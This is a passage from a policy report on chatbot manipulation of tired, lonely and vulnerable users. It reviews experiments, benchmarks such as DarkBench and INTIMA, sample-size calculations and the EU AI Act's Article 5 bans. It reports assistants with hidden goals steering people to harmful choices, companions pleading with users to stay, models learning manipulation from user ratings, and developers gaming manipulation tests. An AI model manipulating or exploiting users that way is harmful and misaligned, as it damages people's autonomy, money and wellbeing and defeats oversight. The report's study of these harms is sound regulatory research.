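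The evidence on lost sleep is better. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities, showed them another person's estimate, and let them revise their own. A student who guessed 400 km, saw 500 and settled on 450 had moved 50% of the way towards the other person's estimate. Students who had been awake for 24 hours moved 43% of the way on average, compared with 34% for rested students. Most of the difference came from advice given by a mediocre adviser, where the sleepless students moved 34% and the rested students 22%. With a very good adviser, the sleepless students moved 53% and the rested students 47%, a difference that could be chance. The sleepless students also gained more accuracy from the good adviser, so taking more advice wasn't necessarily a mistake.

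*Sleep Deprivation Disrupts the Gatekeeping Role of Confidence in Belief Updating* reports two preregistered studies, with 36 and 49 people. After 24 hours without sleep, participants changed their beliefs more often when they heard what others thought, even beliefs they had held confidently. They did so whether the others agreed or disagreed, which looks more like unstable belief than deference to others. In a consumer example from *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, sleep-deprived people rated an ugly refrigerator lower in quality than rested people did and were less likely to buy it.

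A whole night without sleep probably makes people rely more on other people's opinions and on appearances. It is much less clear whether an ordinary tiring day does the same. Häusser and colleagues cite experiments in which anxiety made people take more advice, apparently by lowering their self-esteem, while anger made them take less. A law that treats "emotional distress" as a single weakness will misjudge how vulnerable some of these people are.

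No published study appears to have tested whether fatigue makes people easier for an AI to persuade. In the closest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through. They moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. While the sensing was secret, they also rated the chatbot that used it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

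The chatbot without the data also lacked the instructions to adapt, so the comparison changed two things at once. In an earlier test of the chatbot's replies, judges saw emotional adaptation in over 99% of cases when it had both, 15% when it had only the instructions, and under 3% when it had only the data. Wei and colleagues did not separate the two when they measured persuasion, and did not compare tired people with rested ones. Their result concerns a chatbot that responds to a person's state, whatever that state is.

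A long session with a chatbot does not necessarily make people easier to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the model became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while human persuaders stayed about the same. Participants may have got used to the model's style.

### How many users are in serious difficulty

Companies have published some estimates of how many users are in a vulnerable state. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these figures for the share of users in a given week:

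- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so these percentages represent at least 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some people counted in more than one category. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

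Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, led a study that counted conversations instead of people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Severe potential for distorting beliefs about reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

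About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot and reliance on it. This supports the idea that such users are at greater risk, but the same model rated both the user's condition and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so a conversation might score high on both simply because it was dramatic.

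Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so vulnerable people may well be satisfied with replies that harm them.

Both sets of figures describe people in serious trouble. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, severe vulnerability means something like acute crisis or immediate danger, and a stressed person who is coping counts as mild. Article 5(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would cover roughly the same people as these figures. Neither company estimated how many users are merely worn out or lonely on a given evening, though that number is presumably far larger. Figures for a single week also leave out people who become vulnerable the following week, for example by losing a job or a parent.

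### Loneliness and heavy use

Loneliness is especially relevant when deciding who is vulnerable to companion chatbots. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal to adolescents, particularly those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. If lonely people are drawn to a product that makes them lonelier, the case for protecting them is strong. But it is difficult to tell whether using a chatbot made someone lonely or they started using it because they already were.

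The largest experiment on this is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants either chose their own topics or got a daily prompt, which was personal for some (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for) and impersonal for others (such as how historical events shaped technology).

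The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence (on a 1-to-5 scale) and 0.03 lower on loneliness (on a 1-to-4 scale) than people who used text. People who had personal conversations scored 0.03 higher on loneliness but 0.06 lower on dependence than people who chose their own topics. The more human-sounding product and the more intimate topics therefore did not increase dependence, contrary to what one might expect.

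The engaging voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Adjusting these comparisons for time therefore leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping people there longer. The advantages of the voice versions also faded among people who used them a lot.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. People quote this result most often, but it's the one that the random assignment does not support, because participants chose how long to continue beyond a five-minute minimum. Average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and become lonelier without either causing the other. To test the effect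 of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes and others to, say, an hour, and get both groups to comply. If they expected the hour to do harm, they would also have to justify it to an ethics committee.

The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. A later study with a comparison group, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on their dealings with other people. Averages like these can hide a minority who are badly affected. Most participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a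 companion chatbot, and the average age was 40, so the trial is also weak evidence of how Character.AI affects a lonely 15-year-old.

People who talk to a chatbot for hours are more likely to be lonely or dependent, and the company already knows how long they spend. Regulators can therefore use heavy use as a warning sign, whether it is a cause or a result of these problems. But the finding is weak grounds for a daily time limit, because if loneliness drives the use, a limit would restrict access to the chatbot without making people less lonely.

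### The data needed to protect people

A chatbot has to work out that a user is lonely before it can treat her more carefully, and a company can use the same information to sell her things. The law firm Osborne Clarke observes that traders can already detect when consumers are grieving or short of money and tailor their practices to exploit it. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. A note that a user has seemed desperate for three weeks could save her life, but it would also be valuable to an advertiser selling loans.

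Detection also produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of users are emotionally dependent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only 12% of those it flags are dependent. That error rate may be acceptable if the chatbot only suggests calling a friend. It is more troubling if the company stores a mental health label for almost 10,000 people who aren't dependent.

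EU law treats health information as special-category data and protects it more strictly than other personal data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, argues that protecting consumers by categories such as age or health could conflict with the limits that the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act place on using such data. The conflict arises mainly if a law requires companies to find out who is vulnerable, rather than only forbidding them to exploit what they know.

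The Digital Fairness Act mostly takes the second course. For example, its proposed restriction on personalized pricing protects vulnerable consumers only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are vulnerable, and it does not require traders to process extra personal data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to check, because a chatbot company that avoids measuring distress could say it didn't know a user was vulnerable.

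A better rule might let a company infer distress in order to offer help, but require it to delete the inference soon afterwards and forbid it from using the inference to choose prices, offers or ways to keep the user talking. The rule would not need to define how severe the distress must be. If a company labelled the commuter "exhausted" and timed an offer accordingly, a court could hold it responsible without deciding how exhausted she was. The rule would be harder to enforce if the model had learned in training to respond to exhaustion without producing a label.

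## Testing whether a system manipulates people

A chatbot that has learned to exploit people's exhaustion without labelling anyone "exhausted" leaves little evidence in its records. Testers can still expose it by observing what it writes and what people do afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues call how often a model attempts manipulation its "propensity", and its success in changing beliefs or actions its "efficacy". Cheap tests measure only propensity, because measuring efficacy requires human participants and costs far more.

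### Scripted prompts

The cheapest method is to send a model a fixed list of messages and have another language model score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, such as favouring the developer's own products or posing as the user's friend. It tested 14 models, now old, with three language models as judges. On average, 48% of replies showed the dark pattern, and the rate ranged from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst.

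The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behavior, so this doesn't mean that chatbots manipulate people half the time. The average also combines very different behaviors. Models changed the meaning of a text they were supposed to rephrase or summarize in 79% of cases, but were sycophantic in only 13%. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, is hardly manipulation.

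Newer benchmarks focus on companionship. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companions. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands her. A reply can encourage the attachment, such as by claiming human feelings, or set a boundary, such as by suggesting that she talk to friends. All four systems tested encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives low marks for fostering dependence but also for a cold "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional", so a model can't score well by refusing to discuss feelings.

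A test of single replies misses manipulation that builds up over a conversation. Kran and colleagues also had no access to companies' system prompts, so their results may not show how the finished products behave. They recommend that developers train on the published prompts to remove dark patterns, but a good score afterwards may only show that the model has learned to handle those 660 messages. A regulator would do better to keep its prompts secret and send them to the finished app.

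### Simulated users

A chatbot that behaves well in its first reply may behave badly by its tenth, so researchers can test it by simulating a user for a whole conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a script for a user who becomes emotionally dependent in stages. Early on, the simulated user mentions ignoring a friend's call so they could stay with the chatbot, and asks what would happen if the chatbot disappeared.

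For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models. They used 809 measures of good and bad behaviour, covering much more than manipulation. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that looked for it. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the verdict of the model used as a judge 83.3% of the time.

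Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter when testing for manipulation. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that simulated users fail to reproduce the friction real people bring to a conversation, which can make a chatbot look better than it is. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published experiments on people. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. However, a study by Kirk and colleagues (2026), cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), found similar trends in participants and their simulated "twins".

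Simulation can also exaggerate a problem. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to manipulate people about public policy, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users but only 30.3% of those to real ones. Repeating a test with several simulators shows whether the result depends on one of them, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that this can't replace testing with real people.

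A developer can get a good score on a manipulation test by simulating cheerful, stable users, ending the conversations early or switching off the app's memory. Even a fair simulation mainly measures attempts to manipulate, since a simulated user has no money to lose.

### Audits of real conversations

Logs record how a product treats its real users, including the effects of its system prompt and memory. Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations and also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the chatbot had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

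The audit examined conversations one at a time, so it would largely miss dependence that developed over months. The first-stage filter also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe warning signs. There was no comparison group, so if someone leaves her partner after a chatbot calls him toxic, researchers can't tell from the log whether she would have left anyway.

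Researchers without access to a company's logs depend on volunteers to share their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Such conversations can show what harm looks like, but not how common it is.

A company that audits itself decides what to count. It could define "severe" narrowly, leave out its companion characters, or publish only an average over all conversations. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the Claude audit, so an overall average hides the much higher rates in conversations about relationships.

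### Experiments with people

To show that a chatbot changed what people chose, researchers need to assign people to different versions at random. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The researchers told the first to act in the user's interest. They gave the second a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

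About half of the participants considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The rest considered three emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a response based on self-blame. Participants rated the options, chatted for at least ten turns and rated them again.

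| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The figures include moves from one harmful option to another. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the numbers here match its detailed results.)

Giving the assistant a list of tactics made no clear difference, although with 37 to 41 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest one. If the result holds, a law that only prohibits a list of tactics will miss assistants that pursue a hidden goal with methods of their own. User satisfaction wouldn't reveal them either. In the financial cases, 87% of people with the hidden-goal assistant and 79% of those whose assistant also had the tactics found it helpful.

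The choices were hypothetical, and the main comparisons treated each person's three decisions as if they came from three people, which overstates the certainty of the results. The effect was large enough to remain in an analysis that allowed for this. A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the assistants to manipulate people. The experiment shows what a model can do when a company gives it a harmful goal, but it doesn't measure how often commercial products behave this way.

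Akbulut and colleagues ran nine larger experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. Another third chatted with a model that had a covert goal but instructions not to deceive or invent facts. The remaining third chatted with a model told to use manipulative tactics. Participants could then give up some of their bonus payment to support a cause, invest in their chosen fund or get a trial of a food supplement. The organizations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that until afterwards.

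These percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers only people who had initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
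| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where the model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a covert goal. But it was not significantly better at changing people's minds, and the donation rates were practically identical. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate did make more people switch.

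One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. The count of attempts is also uncertain, because the judge model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

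The law determines whether a regulator needs to measure attempts at manipulation or their success. Counting guilt trips is enough if the law forbids a company from making its chatbot guilt-trip people, but if the law requires harm, the regulator has to show that the guilt trips caused it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a way to measure both attempts and success. Participants plan a trip with a chatbot over 15 turns, and at five fixed points it tries to manipulate them, for instance by favouring a brand. They make a choice after each attempt, and can flag any message they find suspicious during the conversation. Researchers can then compare how often the chatbot tried to manipulate people, how often they noticed and how often they went along with it.

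### Choosing a comparison

The result of an experiment depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Comparing it with a group that uses no AI shows the total effect of adding a chatbot, but comparing it with a persuasive alternative will make it look harmless. In their health experiments, Akbulut and colleagues presented the comparison cards as reviews from focus groups, and these cards changed more minds than those in the other domains. This may partly explain why the AI did relatively badly in health. A developer could exploit the same effect by testing its sales chatbot against an aggressive brochure.

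A neutral AI is a better comparison for measuring the effect of a hidden goal, because both groups have a conversation. For example, a regulator could test a shopping assistant by comparing the app on sale to a version without its sales instructions. But a neutral AI is only approximately neutral. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, over a quarter of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option even with the neutral assistant.

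A company replacing its sales staff with a chatbot can compare the chatbot with a human persuader to find out whether customers will be worse off, but a chatbot that manipulates people no more than a pushy salesman does is still manipulative.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of people choose an overpriced loan after talking to a neutral assistant, and a regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 13% with the commercial version. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

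n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.13. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The trial therefore needs about 3,540 people in total, and more if some drop out. Detecting a rise half as large, to 11.5%, would take about 6,700 per group.

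Trials that are too small can make a manipulative product look safe. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, donations rose from 12.1% with the cards to 14.7% with the model told to manipulate. The difference was not statistically significant with about 1,200 people in each group, and detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 2,700 per group. A regulator shouldn't accept "no significant effect" as proof of safety. It could decide in advance on the largest increase it would tolerate and require a trial big enough to rule out anything larger.

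Ordinary trials are too small to detect rare harms. If 10% of users would take out a bad loan anyway, and a chatbot pushes one more user in a thousand into it, detecting the rise to 10.1% would take about 1.4 million people per group. A trial needs fewer people when the harm seldom happens otherwise, as with a psychiatric emergency, but detecting a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand still requires about 23,500 per group.

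If a chatbot harms one in a thousand users, a group of 1,770 has a 17% chance of containing no cases, even if the harm never occurs without the chatbot. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, a regulator would need to test about 3,000 people and find none harmed. In an app with 10 million users, that rate would mean 10,000 people harmed.

Researchers can run smaller trials by recruiting the people most at risk. Suppose the harm affects only the 2% of users who are susceptible, and the chatbot raises their risk from 1% to 6%. Across all users, that is one extra case in a thousand. A trial of susceptible users alone could detect the increase with about 210 people per group, but it would have to expose the most vulnerable people to something the researchers believe is dangerous.

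### Vulnerable participants and longer trials

Researchers usually avoid this problem by leaving vulnerable people out. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, used imaginary situations, and afterwards explained which options were harmful. Akbulut and colleagues limited the stakes to small bonuses and ended with a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. These precautions are reasonable, but the results may understate the danger to someone who is ill or in debt.

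If the product is already on the market, researchers can include vulnerable people more ethically by randomly giving some existing users a version without the suspected feature, such as the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Nobody then faces more manipulation than before. The researchers would still need consent, a way to help users in crisis and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

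Most experiments measure people's choices immediately after the chat, so they can't show whether someone later cancels the purchase or becomes attached to the chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

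At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, more so with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A one-session test would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

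### What the law requires

No major law yet requires a company to run a randomized trial for manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It does not impose a general duty to test for manipulation.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers is more specific. It names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess and lists possible methods, from sets of questions to studies with people, but lets the developer choose. It mainly covers influence on large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits an election campaign better than a companion app that exploits one lonely user.

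The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks every year, including risks to users' mental well-being, and to pay for independent audits, but it doesn't prescribe an experiment. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. An operator could comply with that requirement without testing whether its chatbot pressures people to stay in a conversation.

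## Applying the European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU has banned the most harmful kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025, but it doesn't generally require companies to test chatbots for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques on anybody, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which excludes most of the commercial pressure that chatbots put on people.

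### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines. It did not change the wording of the bans on manipulation in points (a) and (b) or the restriction on emotion recognition in point (f), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

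The omnibus added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The transparency duties in Article 50 began in August 2026 as planned. According to the trade site emailexpert, the omnibus postponed only one of them, the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, says there is also a 16-month delay to the duties for many "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows but regulates closely.

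| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities, and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | Four-month delay |
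| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition in other settings | 2 December 2027 | 16-month delay |

### The technique or the vulnerability

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide each ban into four conditions, all of which a regulator has to establish. The simplest is that somebody supplied or used the AI system in the EU, which covers both the provider that puts an app on the market and a business that uses it.

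Point (a) also requires a subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or that objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. One example is an AI system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages tailored to them.

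Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. An open guilt trip can therefore fall under the ban, although Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes point (a) as targeting manipulation that happens "without the individual noticing", which is the typical case but not the only one.

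The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The Commission thinks the ban covers this, such as when a model picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or learns to win good ratings from people by manipulating them. It makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

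This broad reading of "purposefully" does not fit easily with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, could decide that the word requires a human purpose.

Under point (b), the AI system must exploit a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation", but it can use any technique to do so. The Commission interprets the last category as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. It accepts that some temporary conditions may count, including unemployment and serious debt. It excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting loneliness can still breach point (a).

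A company does not exploit vulnerable people merely because its product works badly for them. An app that blind people can't use, for example, is inaccessible but not exploitative. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data isn't automatically exploitative either, but it becomes so if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing about it.

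### Distorted decisions

The technique or exploitation must have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" behaviour. A written instruction to make users feel guilty would be good evidence of an objective. Without such evidence, a regulator can rely on the effect. The Commission does not require the effect to have fully materialised, only good indications, from scientific knowledge or data on real users, that the system can produce it.

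Under point (a), the ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Point (b) doesn't require this impairment. The Commission explains that children and the other listed groups are already less able to make informed decisions and can't protect themselves the way other adults might.

The Commission judges whether a distortion is material by asking how a system would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test based on the "average consumer" in consumer law. But regulators may consider the effect on specific individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception could be important for a chatbot that manipulates only a few susceptible users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did.

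### Causation and significant harm

A regulator has to connect the technique to the person's behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm. The Commission asks for a "plausible" link rather than a certain one. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life that the company knew nothing about.

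The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act doesn't define "significant" harm, so the Commission lists factors to weigh: how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. The Commission also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so a small loss probably doesn't become significant just because a million people suffer it.

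The Commission's guidelines include two examples of companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission uses it to illustrate psychological harm under the ban. The second has a human-like design that makes it more appealing and keeps users more engaged, but it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban does not cover the second app, though it could look identical to the first when a user installs it.

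### Lawful persuasion

The bans do not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its aims, uses accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Consent can also matter, so a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if its students know about them and freely choose to take it. Recital 29 adds that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation "in themselves".

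In one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, which closely resembles the case of the tired commuter, an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But overpaying for a pair of headphones is hardly significant harm, so a company could do to the commuter what the Commission itself calls manipulation without breaching Article 5.

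### A companion app that pleads with its user

Suppose a 40-year-old man who lives alone talks to a companion app every night. The company has instructed the app to respond with pleas to stay when he says goodbye. The app then offers a subscription that would let it "stay" with him until morning. A year later he has stopped seeing his friends, barely sleeps and has severe depression. He isn't poor and had no disability when he started using the app, and the company's data show other heavy users deteriorating in the same way.

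| Facts | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| The case as described | Probably applies, if a plausible link connects the pleading to the depression | Does not apply, because loneliness is not on the list |
| The user is 14 | Probably applies, and the harm is easier to establish | Probably applies if the app exploits children's immaturity in particular |
| The only likely harm is €20 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
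| The pleading arose from training | Depends on what the company did to prevent it | Does not apply |

In the original case, the pleading plays on the man's loneliness, and the written instruction shows the company's objective. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements. The company's best defence is probably that he made an informed decision, since he knew the price and that he was talking to a machine. The regulator could reply that he also decided to stay every night, and that he could not resist the pleading even though he knew what it was.

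The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues would help the regulator only a little, because it found less than half a minute of extra chatting, a far smaller effect than a year of lost sleep. The company could also argue that loneliness caused both his heavy use and his depression, and data on other heavy users would not refute this. A trial that removed the pleading for some users would be better evidence.

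Point (b) does not apply, however badly the man is harmed, because he was not vulnerable due to his age, a disability or his social or economic situation. It might apply if he had already had chronic depression when he installed the app, because the Commission's definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments.

**If the user is 14**, point (b) could apply, because age is one of the vulnerabilities it lists. The Commission considers children especially likely to form attachments to AI and recommends a precautionary approach to potential harm to them. It describes a system that simulates human emotions to foster unhealthy attachment in children and keep them engaged.

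But the Commission also says that point (a) takes precedence if the exploitation works regardless of the person's vulnerabilities. If the app uses the same kind of pleas on everyone, the regulator should therefore use point (a), while taking the effects on children into account. It would then have to show that the pleas appreciably impaired the child's ability to make an informed decision. An app that targets teenagers, or has learned to use stronger pleas on them, falls under point (b).

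Saying that it bans children and didn't know this user was one may be a weak defence for the company. For a 2026 report by DIGILAW Clinique (a law clinic at Sciences Po) and BEUC (the European consumer organisation), researchers tried to register with Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI as children below the minimum age. Both refused, but then accepted the same email address with an older age. Neither reacted when the user later hinted at being younger. Replika blocked the email address, and when a user hinted at being a minor, it asked for confirmation that they were over 18. The company can reasonably foresee that some children will get in if all they have to do is change their date of birth.

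**The harm is €20.** Suppose the man buys one month's subscription, regrets it and cancels, with no other ill effects. Losing €20 is not significant harm. That probably wouldn't change if a million customers each lost €20, even though the company would have made €20 million.

However, the bans also cover harm that is reasonably likely to occur. If the same pleading is likely to make other users severely dependent, the regulator can act against the app even though this man lost only €20. The app is outside Article 5 only if no one is likely to suffer anything much worse than the €20 loss. Even then, EU consumer law applies, and the Commission notes that this law does not require the harm to be significant.

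**The pleading arose from training.** Suppose nobody told the companion to plead, but it learned to because users rated clingy replies highly. On the Commission's reading, point (a) can still apply because of the effect on users. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the company took appropriate steps to prevent the harm. A company that tested how its companion says goodbye, trained it not to plead and missed a rare exception would have a good defence. It would lose that defence if it left the behaviour in place after its own experiments showed that pleading kept people in the app.

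If the Court of Justice decided that "purposefully" requires human intent, the company would not breach point (a), at least until it found out what its system was doing. Point (b) does not contain the word, so a company whose chatbot had learned to exploit 14-year-olds would find it harder to use lack of intent as a defence.

### Emotion recognition and disclosure

Some of the Act's other rules apply without proof of harm. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Article doesn't specify a type of data, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore stops an employer from analysing employees' voices for signs of anger, but not from running a program that labels their written messages "angry".

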